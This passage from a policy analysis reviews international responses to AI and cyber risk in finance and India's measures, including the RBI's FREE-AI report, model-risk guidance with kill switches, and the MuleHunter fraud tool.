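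Of the security officers, 44% thought AI was effective or very effective at identifying and responding to threats compared with traditional methods, and 41% thought it was moderately effective. They rated the shortage of people who understand both AI and cyber security as the biggest challenge. One of their main ethical and regulatory concerns was how much AI should decide by itself.

Adrian doesn't specify the guardrails. A sensible rule would depend on how much harm a mistaken action could do and how easily staff could reverse it. Software could disconnect a laptop automatically, since a mistake would at worst inconvenience its user, but only a duty officer should be able to disconnect a bank from the payment system. A central bank also has to protect the tool's results, because a list of its unfixed flaws would help an attacker. As with other confidential data, a local model is safer if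 a good enough one is available.

### Obstacles

Secrecy about unfixed software flaws is partly justified. If a central bank tells 50 institutions about a flaw, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 39%. It is usually safer to tell the software's maker first and everyone else when a fix is ready. But banks also keep quiet for worse reasons, such as fear of a fine or of losing depositors. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that sharing arrangements may need better legal protection, and more reciprocity so that members share information as well as receive it. Some governments also have a conflict of interest because they use undisclosed flaws for spying.

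Rivalry between states limits how widely they will share information. Aldasoro and colleagues acknowledge this for threat intelligence, which can reveal how a country watches its opponents. The G7 has only seven member countries, with the European Union also taking part, and does not include China or India. On 19 May its finance ministers and central bank governors consulted Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea, but the communiqué from that session (G7, 2026) covers growth and trade imbalances and contains no cyber commitments. Divisions are just as clear at the IMF, where delegates walked out on a Russian official at a steering committee meeting in October, as Shalal, Lawder and Strupczewski (2026) reported in *IMFC chair says global economy resilient; delegates walk out on Russian official*. Countries that distrust each other like this won't exchange intelligence, but they can still use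 the same reporting form and install the same fixes.

Access to the strongest models is also unequal. Anthropic's programme for defensive use of Mythos began with 12 founding partners. Japan's government and major financial institutions later obtained access, according to Global Finance, but a small country's central bank has much less bargaining power. Dawn reported in May that the US government would be able to evaluate technology companies' new models before release, which most other governments cannot do.

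This inequality may matter less than it seems for widely used software, because the software's makers send fixes to customers everywhere. Banks in poorer countries are often slow to install those fixes, but installing them faster takes staff and money more than a powerful model. These banks also rely more on small local suppliers, whose programs are less familiar to attackers' AI but take longer to repair. Adrian and colleagues recommend using scarce computing power on those programs first. That seems right, since a company in California is unlikely to look for flaws in the software behind a small country's payment system.

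The international bodies involved can't compel anyone to act. Aldasoro and colleagues write that the G7 has committed to enhancing information sharing. But in the May communiqué (G7, 2026), the ministers and governors say only that their Cyber Expert Group is working to map AI risks and, "where appropriate", to improve information sharing and identify good practice. Under that wording, a member could comply without sharing anything. In June, the G7's leaders said that the risks required sharing and coordination among regulators, banks and technology companies, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). Only national law, or EU law such as DORA, can require firms to do this.

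### What governments have agreed since July

Since Adrian's article, governments have mostly agreed on broad aims. G20 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September. According to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards*, they highlighted AI's potential to improve cyber resilience and stressed the need to manage its risks. Even a vague G20 agreement covers China, India and Russia, which are not in the G7.

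The IMF published its stability report on 13 October, during its annual meetings with the World Bank in Bangkok (12 to 18 October). Geng and Liu (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, that the IMF called cyber threats a growing systemic risk and recommended better resilience testing of financial firms. Two days after the report came out, Georgieva (2026) also called for resilience testing of banks in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*. She wrote that regulators had stepped up international coordination and should continue to do so, and that governments and companies should rapidly expand their cyber defences, with priorities suited to each country's level of cyber maturity. This allows for the gap between rich and poor countries better than Adrian's July list does, but like Adrian, she proposed no deadline or new body.

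On a panel on 16 October, Georgieva compared AI to a Formula 1 race without barriers to protect the spectators. Yet she thought it appropriate for the industry to regulate itself, with input from society and from countries with large AI sectors, because governments were poorly placed to oversee something that changes so fast. AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, disagreed and said that testing and disclosure should not be completely voluntary. *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026) quotes him as saying that "it cannot only be companies making these decisions". On cyber risk, Clark has the better argument, because the losses from an attack fall largely on banks and their customers, and so a developer has too little reason to pay for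 all the worthwhile precautions.

Member countries discussed in Bangkok what to call the technology. The United States wanted the steering committee's joint statement to use "super intelligence", and Germany's finance minister said he would keep saying "artificial intelligence". On 17 October, the committee's chair issued a statement that refers to "advanced intelligence technologies", which looks like a compromise. According to the statement, these technologies had boosted investment and trade but also carried risks (Lawder, 2026, *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks*).

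The most promising news from Bangkok was that Bailey said he was more optimistic than a month earlier that countries would agree on common standards for testing AI. With such standards, a central bank that couldn't get access to a new model could at least learn from another country's tests how dangerous it was. The next G7 exercises will show how much countries still cooperate in practice despite their disagreements. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. In the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026), Francis Brooke of the US Treasury promised deeper practical cooperation through the group. Inviting India or Brazil to take part in an exercise would be a modest way to start, since participants can rehearse a response together without revealing real weaknesses.

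## India: the press coverage and the Reserve Bank's own measures

Indian outlets reported Adrian's article on the day it appeared. In the Hindi edition of Business Standard, a business daily, अंशु (2026) reported that the IMF had advised central banks to step up their monitoring. The journalist linked the article to India's own plans, noting in the summary that the government and financial regulators are promoting AI in credit assessment, fraud detection, customer service and regulatory monitoring. The English version of the headline is "IMF urges stronger AI safeguards as India deepens financial sector adoption", and a reader could easily take the "as" to mean that the IMF was responding to India.

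Business Standard made the connection to Indian policy itself. Adrian never mentions India, and comes closest when he says that SupTech expertise is scarce in emerging markets.

Business Today's *IMF warns AI could amplify financial risks* (2026), published about three hours earlier, doesn't mention India in its headline or summary. The summary makes Adrian sound more emphatic than he was. It says he thinks AI is "no longer merely improving efficiency" and is becoming deeply embedded in trading, lending, market infrastructure and supervision. That quoted phrase isn't in his article, where he calls the effect on trading so far evolutionary. On market infrastructure, he wrote only that exchanges, clearinghouses and payment systems "may use AI for system monitoring and anomaly detection".

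Business Standard's addition is accurate, though. Sanjay Malhotra, governor of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank and bank supervisor, met the heads of public and selected private banks about a week before the IMF article. He urged them to adopt AI, strengthen their cybersecurity and serve customers better, according to Mirza's *RBI urges banks to use AI, strengthen cybersecurity* (2026). In September, Deputy Governor S C Murmu asked lenders to use more AI to spot early signs that borrowers are in trouble, according to Times of Oman's *RBI Deputy Governor urges lenders to use AI, ML* (2026).

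Indian officials want AI to help extend lending to people and firms that banks have ignored, a motive that hardly figures in Adrian's article. Informist's *AI models need more scrutiny before full adoption by banks* reports a speech in which the government's banking secretary, Nagaraju, said that small and medium-sized firms produce about 30% of India's GDP and 44% of its exports but can't get enough credit. He thought AI could help by analysing unconventional data about borrowers, but wanted more scrutiny of the models before banks scale them up.

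### How many Indian lenders use AI

In December 2024, the RBI announced a committee to write a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI (FREE-AI). The main Indian figures come from two surveys of banks, other lenders and fintechs that the RBI ran to inform the committee's August 2025 report. In the larger survey, 127 of 612 supervised firms (20.8%) were using or developing AI. Most of them relied on simple rule-based systems or moderately complex machine learning, and the smallest urban co-operative banks reported no AI.

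Of the 583 applications the firms listed, about 16% were for customer support, 14% for credit decisions, 12% for sales and marketing, and 11% for cybersecurity. Among the firms with AI, only 15% had tools for interpreting a model's output, such as software that estimates Shapley values, and only 18% kept audit logs. Without a log, a lender may be unable to find out why it refused someone a loan six months ago.

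The 20.8% figure overstates actual use because it includes firms that were still developing their first system. It also counts a village-level lender and a bank with a hundred million customers equally, so it understates how much of the financial system AI affects. If the 127 firms held 80% of all loans, for example, AI could already affect most borrowers in India. These firms' share of loans is more informative for assessing financial stability, while the number of firms is more useful to a government that wants small lenders to benefit from AI. Officials have strongly encouraged adoption, so it has probably risen since the survey.

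### The FREE-AI report

Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay, chaired the eight-member committee. It included members from both a large user of AI and a large supplier: an executive at HDFC Bank and a researcher who led work on AI security at Microsoft India. It had no member from a consumer organisation.

The report starts from seven principles, which it calls sutras: trust is the foundation; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. These can conflict, for example when a neural network predicts defaults better than a simple formula but is harder to understand. "Innovation over restraint" then seems to support using the network, while "understandable by design" seems to support using the formula. The principles don't settle such cases, so most of the practical content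 is in the 26 recommendations.

Three of the six headings in the recommendations, governance, protection and assurance, cover much the same ground as Adrian's advice on firms. The committee wanted each firm to have an AI policy approved by its board, to check for AI risks when it approves new products, to include AI in its audits and incident reports, and to tell customers when they are dealing with AI. It also recommended that regulators keep a sector-wide repository, built from firms' inventories, to track adoption and concentration.

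The other three headings (infrastructure, policy and capacity) are about getting firms to use more AI. The committee proposed shared data and computing power, an "AI innovation sandbox" in which firms can develop and test systems, Indian AI models built for finance, and lighter compliance requirements for low-risk uses. It also suggested that supervisors be lenient about a firm's first AI error if the firm had taken the expected precautions.

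Such leniency would encourage firms to report mistakes but wouldn't help customers who have lost money. IndiaCorpLaw's *Financial Regulation in the Age of AI* (2026) said in January that it was unclear how people harmed by AI in Indian finance could get redress, and argued that a good liability framework would make new users more willing to trust AI.

Shared models and infrastructure can both help and harm financial stability. A small lender that could not build its own credit model could get a decent one from a common platform, and India would depend less on foreign suppliers. But a flaw in a shared Indian model would affect every lender that used it, as would a flaw in a shared American one. The committee's recommendation to track concentration should therefore also cover the shared systems it wants India to build.

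### The RBI's model-risk guidance

The RBI has turned part of this into guidance for firms. It proposed principles for credit models in August 2024 and widened them to every kind of model after the FREE-AI report.

| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | FREE-AI report | Recommendations from a committee |
| April 2026 | Utkarsh 2029, the RBI's strategy to March 2029 | In force; plans regulatory frameworks for AI |
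| June 2026 | Advisory on AI-accelerated cyber threats | Issued to regulated firms |
| 24 June 2026 | Draft guidance on model risk | Replaced by the December guidance |
| November 2026 | Cybersecurity rulebook for non-bank payment operators | Issued |
| 3 December 2026 | Guidance on model risk | Issued |

The RBI (2026) invited comments on the draft until 24 July, the day after Adrian's article appeared. India had therefore worked out most of its approach before the IMF gave its advice.

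EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that the RBI issued the guidance on 3 December and said further AI requirements may follow, but gave no timetable. Suryaa News (2026), a Telugu-language outlet, also describes the guidance as final. It covers eleven kinds of firm, from foreign banks to rural co-operatives and credit bureaus. Nearly every sentence in the draft is about what firms "should" do, and the RBI's binding Directions prevail wherever the two conflict. A bank that ignores the guidance can still expect its supervisor to raise the matter at the next inspection.

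RBI's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) describes what firms have to do in more detail than the December version, whose main points match the draft's.

The lender first has to list the model in its inventory, because firms shouldn't use unlisted models. The definition of a model is very broad. In the RBI's example, even a basic spreadsheet that calculates loan prices counts as a model if the lender uses its results to set interest rates. A firm that lists only the software its IT department calls AI would miss many of the tools that affect customers.

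Next, the lender assigns the model to a risk tier according to how much it matters, how complex it is, and how far the lender relies on it or lets it act alone. An important model must not get a lower tier just because it is simple. If the lender rated importance and complexity from 1 to 5 and took the average, the pricing spreadsheet might get 5 for importance and 1 for complexity and so score only 3, even though one wrong cell could misprice every loan. Taking the higher of the two scores would avoid this. The board's risk committee has to approve every high-risk model before the lender uses it, and the lender reviews all the tiers at least once a year.

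The lender then has to validate the model independently, even if the software company supplies a certificate. The contract should give the lender enough documentation to do this, audit rights for both the lender and the RBI, and a way to leave. If the software company won't disclose enough, the lender should limit what it uses the model for. It should also consider the risks of an update changing the model's behaviour and of depending on one of only a few suppliers.

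Independent validation will be the hardest part for small firms. If a lender tests the model on 400 past loans, of which 20 defaulted, and the model flagged 12 of those 20, its catch rate is 60%. But with so few defaults, the true rate could be between about 39% and 78%. A rural co-operative bank may not have an employee who can do this calculation and doesn't also use the model.

The guidance lets firms scale their efforts to their size and risks, but small lenders would still have too few defaults to test a model on. It would be better for them to pool their data and commission one thorough validation, then each check that the model works for their own kind of borrower. If 200 lenders each spent ₹2 million on a full validation, they would spend ₹400 million in total. A joint validation for ₹10 million, plus ₹300,000 of local checks for each lender, would cost ₹70 million and probably find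 more faults. The RBI could help by confirming that this counts as independent validation. Otherwise, small lenders may choose the supplier whose model a big bank has already validated, which is the kind of convergence Adrian warns about.

### Explanations, kill switches and customers

The RBI defines explainability as a model's ability to express the important factors behind its results in an understandable way. This definition doesn't require the explanation to be true, which matters for language models because the reasons they give often omit what influenced the answer. A separate provision partly addresses this gap. When a model isn't fully explainable, firms should check its outputs by other means before using them and validate the model more often.

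Firms set their own thresholds for explainability, with higher ones for decisions that matter to customers. This is reasonable, because a tool that sorts letters needs less explaining than one that refuses mortgages. But two banks could set very different thresholds for the same kind of loan without borrowers knowing.

The draft's demand for a way to switch AI off attracted the most attention. According to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), firms shouldn't run any AI model that they can't shut down immediately if it produces harmful or wrong results. The draft lists kill switches among several ways to override, suspend or deactivate a model. A switch is useful only if the bank can manage without the model, so the section on business continuity, which calls for manual procedures or substitutes, is just as important.

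The RBI goes further than Adrian on human oversight. Under its draft, firms should consider automation bias, over-reliance and "decision fatigue", make sure reviewers know enough to challenge a model, and study overrides and near misses to improve their oversight. The draft doesn't limit how many cases a person may review in an hour, so a bank could formally meet every item and still give its reviewers too little time.

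Under the draft, customers and other outside users should be told when they are interacting with an AI system, such as a chatbot, and customers should also be able to switch to a human. If someone applies on paper and a model rejects the application, they wouldn't necessarily learn that AI was involved. Some summaries overstate the disclosure requirement, including one by DSCI (2026), an Indian industry body for data security, which lists "mandatory customer disclosures when AI drives financial decisions" among the draft's contents.

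The draft also includes the sentence "An RE should not use any model that harms consumer" ("RE" means a regulated entity). Firms can't take this literally, because every fraud detector sometimes blocks an honest payment, which harms the customer. The RBI presumably means unjustified harm, but a lender can't tell from this sentence how many wrongly blocked payments are too many. Firms may end up learning the limit from complaints, since their complaint procedures have to cover the models that customers deal with.

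### Cyber threats

In spring 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Indian regulators and banks feared their existing cybersecurity might not be enough, Outlook Business reported. The RBI's supervision department responded in June with an advisory on AI-accelerated cyber threats. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026) describes the advisory's two main parts. One covers defending a firm's technology against attackers who use AI to find targets, exploit flaws and deceive staff. The other sets out a governance and security framework for the firm's own AI.

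The two parts belong together because new AI tools give attackers new ways into a firm's systems. If a bank connects a chatbot to its customer records, a criminal may be able to extract them with a cleverly worded question instead of breaking into the database. The model-risk draft asks for protection against such manipulated prompts and for limits on how much a chatbot retains between conversations. A firm's security and model-risk staff therefore need to work from the same inventory, or each team may assume the other is responsible for the chatbot.

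The RBI extended its cyber rules in November to payment companies that aren't banks. *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities* (Kawale, 2026) reported that a consolidated rulebook for them includes annual system audits and covers the outside companies that connect cash machines to banks. These companies matter because one may serve many banks. But attackers can exploit a new flaw within days, so how quickly firms have to install fixes probably matters more than an annual audit.

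### The RBI as a user of AI

The RBI's Advanced Supervisory Analytics Group builds models for RBI supervisors. RBI officials have said the group uses machine learning to analyse social media, check whether banks follow know-your-customer rules, and assess banks' governance. All three uses are SupTech, but they need very different safeguards.

The know-your-customer model is the easiest to control. If it flags an account because the customer's address is missing, an inspector can check the file. Social media analysis is less reliable. A wave of posts about a bank may be the first sign that depositors are leaving, but AI has made false rumours easy to produce, so supervisors should check actual withdrawals before they act on the posts. The governance model is the hardest to control because its score is a broad judgment about a bank's management. An inspector can use a low score to decide what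 to ask, but it would be a poor basis for a sanction.

MuleHunter, the RBI's best-known AI tool, is closer to RegTech than to SupTech in the strict sense, because banks use it on their own customers. The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, an RBI subsidiary, built it to help banks find mule accounts, which criminals use to receive stolen money and move it on. Typically, such an account is inactive for months, then receives many payments from strangers and is emptied within minutes. The hub studied nineteen such patterns and first tried the tool with two large public-sector banks.

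False alarms are a serious problem for any tool like this, because mule accounts are rare. Suppose a bank has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 are mules, and the tool catches 90% of the mules while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the honest accounts. It will flag 9,000 mules and almost 50,000 honest customers. Freezing every flagged account would cut off five or six honest customers for each mule. A bank could do much less harm by delaying only large outgoing payments until an employee has checked the account.

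MuleHunter also makes the RBI's job as a supervisor awkward, because a bank that missed obvious mule accounts can tell inspectors that it used the RBI's own tool. Criminals who learn to avoid detection at one bank may also be able to do so at every other bank that uses MuleHunter. The model-risk guidance partly addresses these problems, since banks are supposed to validate every outside model themselves, whatever the supplier says about it. Banks should validate MuleHunter too, and the RBI should make clear that it won't hold a critical validation report against them.

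A tool that covers only one bank's accounts also can't trace the full path of stolen money, which often passes through several banks. The RBI is setting up a digital payments intelligence platform, which should allow banks to share warnings about suspicious payments. The platform could be more useful than any improvement to a single bank's model, but customers it wrongly flags might then have trouble at every bank.

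The RBI's guidance on model risk covers eleven kinds of firm but not the RBI itself, so it doesn't govern the models of the supervisory analytics group. The RBI's strategy, Utkarsh 2029, doesn't obviously fill the gap. The RBI lists "Effective Technology" and "Future-ready Organisation" among the strategy's six pillars. KNN India's *RBI Unveils ‘Utkarsh 2029’ Strategy To Strengthen Regulatory, Tech And Financial Ecosystem* (2026) mentions regulatory frameworks for AI, and Infinity Compliance mentions the adoption of AI and the digitalisation of internal processes. These plans are about regulating AI at other organisations and using more of it at the RBI.

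The RBI may well have internal rules, as about a third of central banks did by late 2024. It could also apply its own guidance to itself with few changes. The analytics group would list its models, a separate team would validate them, and a committee of the RBI's board would approve the riskiest. The RBI would then be following most of Adrian's advice on SupTech. It would also learn which of its demands are hard to meet before it inspects banks for compliance.

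### Where Indian officials differ

Governor Malhotra is the most enthusiastic of the senior officials about AI. According to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*, in August he described AI as "a capability to be responsibly harnessed" and more than a risk to contain. His example was loans that AI would approve and a human would have turned down.

Whether such loans make sense depends on how many borrowers repay. Suppose a lender earns ₹10 on every ₹100 loan that is repaid and loses ₹60 on every one that defaults. If 10% of borrowers default, the lender makes an average of ₹3 per loan. If the default rate doubles to 20% in a recession, it loses an average of ₹4. The break-even rate is about 14%. An AI model trained only on good years can't show whether defaults among new borrowers will stay below that rate in a bad year, and the people whom lenders used to reject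 have the shortest records. A lender can still serve some of these borrowers, but it would be wise to start with small loans and limit their share of its lending.

Alongside his enthusiasm for AI, Malhotra listed steps that banks should take at once. According to Retail Banker International, he said they should list the models they use, adopt a board-approved policy that focuses on outcomes instead of procurement, and be able to explain decisions that materially affect customers. He also wanted them to stress-test their AI, have experts attack it to find weaknesses, and keep meaningful human oversight wherever failure could do material harm. He promised a proportionate approach, since a large bank differs greatly from a small lender with a single off-the-shelf product. That is fair to small lenders, though a wrong decision may hurt their customers just as much.

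Deputy Governor Swaminathan J puts more weight on responsibility. In April he said that the financial sector should "neither be taken in by technological hype nor retreat into being defensive", and that human responsibility must remain central (Business Today, 2026). By December he was asking about AI agents that act for customers. Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026) gives his example of a customer who asks an AI assistant to analyse the month's spending. He asked whether that request also allows the assistant to buy something or move money, and how a bank can distinguish a payment the customer wanted from one the assistant made with the customer's genuine password.

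The December guidance doesn't really cover this, because it applies to models that firms use, and the assistant belongs to the customer. A bank's fraud model may not flag the activity, since the device and password are correct. One solution would be for customers to give the assistant its own login with limits. It might be allowed to read transactions but not pay, or to pay up to ₹2,000 a day to people the customer has paid before. The bank could then tell whether the customer or the assistant had acted, and the outcome of a dispute would depend on whether the assistant had stayed within its limits.

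Chief Economic Adviser V. Anantha Nageswaran, who advises the government, not the RBI, is most concerned about timing. IANS's *CEA Nageswaran urges proactive AI safeguards in financial sector amid rising adoption* (2026) reports that on 7 August he called for a proactive approach to AI safety in finance and warned that policymakers and firms might not be able to wait for risks to appear. He agreed that AI could improve credit assessment and reveal financial stress early.

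Malhotra, Swaminathan and Nageswaran all want banks to use AI with safeguards, and differ mostly in emphasis. Their differences would matter more in a close case, such as a bank that wants to let an AI agent approve small loans next month but hasn't finished testing it. Malhotra's proportionate approach might allow a limited launch, because each loan is small. Swaminathan would presumably ask who is accountable for a wrong decision, and Nageswaran would probably want the tests finished first. A limited launch seems reasonable if it covers only a few hundred loans and a person reviews them afterwards. Nageswaran's caution is more persuasive when many banks want to launch the same agent at once, because its faults will have affected loans at all of them by the time anyone notices.

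### India's measures against the IMF's list

| IMF measure | Indian instrument | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Govern the authority's own SupTech, with explainability and human oversight | None among the rules above, which apply to firms | Standards for the RBI's own models |
| Let AI assist supervisors' judgment without replacing it | Swaminathan's principle of human responsibility | A rule for RBI examiners |
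| Invest in supervisors' skills | Advanced Supervisory Analytics Group; FREE-AI's advice on training regulators | Ordinary examiners' ability to challenge a model |
| Invest in defensive AI, within limits | MuleHunter; the planned payments intelligence platform | Published limits on what the tools may trigger |
| Monitor AI trading and map correlations | Model-risk guidance, for the trading models of banks and other lenders | Mutual funds and brokers, which a different regulator oversees |
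| Make stress tests reflect how AI systems interact | Each firm tests its own models under stress | Firms' effects on one another |
| Gather data on AI use and dependencies | Firms' inventories; FREE-AI's proposed sector-wide repository | In the draft, a duty to send inventories to the RBI |
| Map suppliers, set minimum standards and plan for joint outages | Due diligence, audit rights and fallback plans for each firm | Direct standards for suppliers, and a plan for many firms failing at once |
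| Avoid steering firms to the same suppliers | Firms consider their dependence on a few suppliers; FREE-AI's proposed Indian models | Protection against convergence on whichever model is easiest to validate |
| Strengthen cyber resilience, exercises and information sharing | June advisory; November rulebook for payment operators | Joint rehearsals with foreign authorities |

Most of the Indian instruments apply to one firm at a time, while most of Adrian's concerns about firms involve many of them failing or reacting together. *AI in banking carries huge financial stability risks*, a commentary on the Indian site Policy Circle, makes a similar point about regulators in general. It argues that they need information they don't routinely collect, such as which institutions use AI in trading and which models or data sources those institutions share.

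The RBI could close part of this gap with fairly little extra work, because the guidance requires every regulated firm to keep an inventory of its models anyway. It could ask the 20 largest banks to submit their inventories in a common format, with the supplier and underlying model for each important use. This would give the RBI an initial picture of the most important dependencies. FREE-AI's sector-wide repository could build on these inventories, and small lenders could join later with a much shorter form.

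The gap in trading is harder for the RBI to close, because the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) supervises brokers and mutual funds. SEBI has required them to report their AI systems since 2019, but a list of systems doesn't show whether they would all sell at the same moment. To find that out, SEBI would have to compare trading records, and the RBI would have to add the banks' positions. The two regulators already meet in the Financial Stability and Development Council, where India's financial regulators and finance ministry coordinate. NIPFP, a research institute under that ministry, recommends five priorities for India, including safeguards against AI risks to the whole financial system and faster adoption of SupTech. A joint study of how closely the largest funds and banks trade together would serve both of these priorities.
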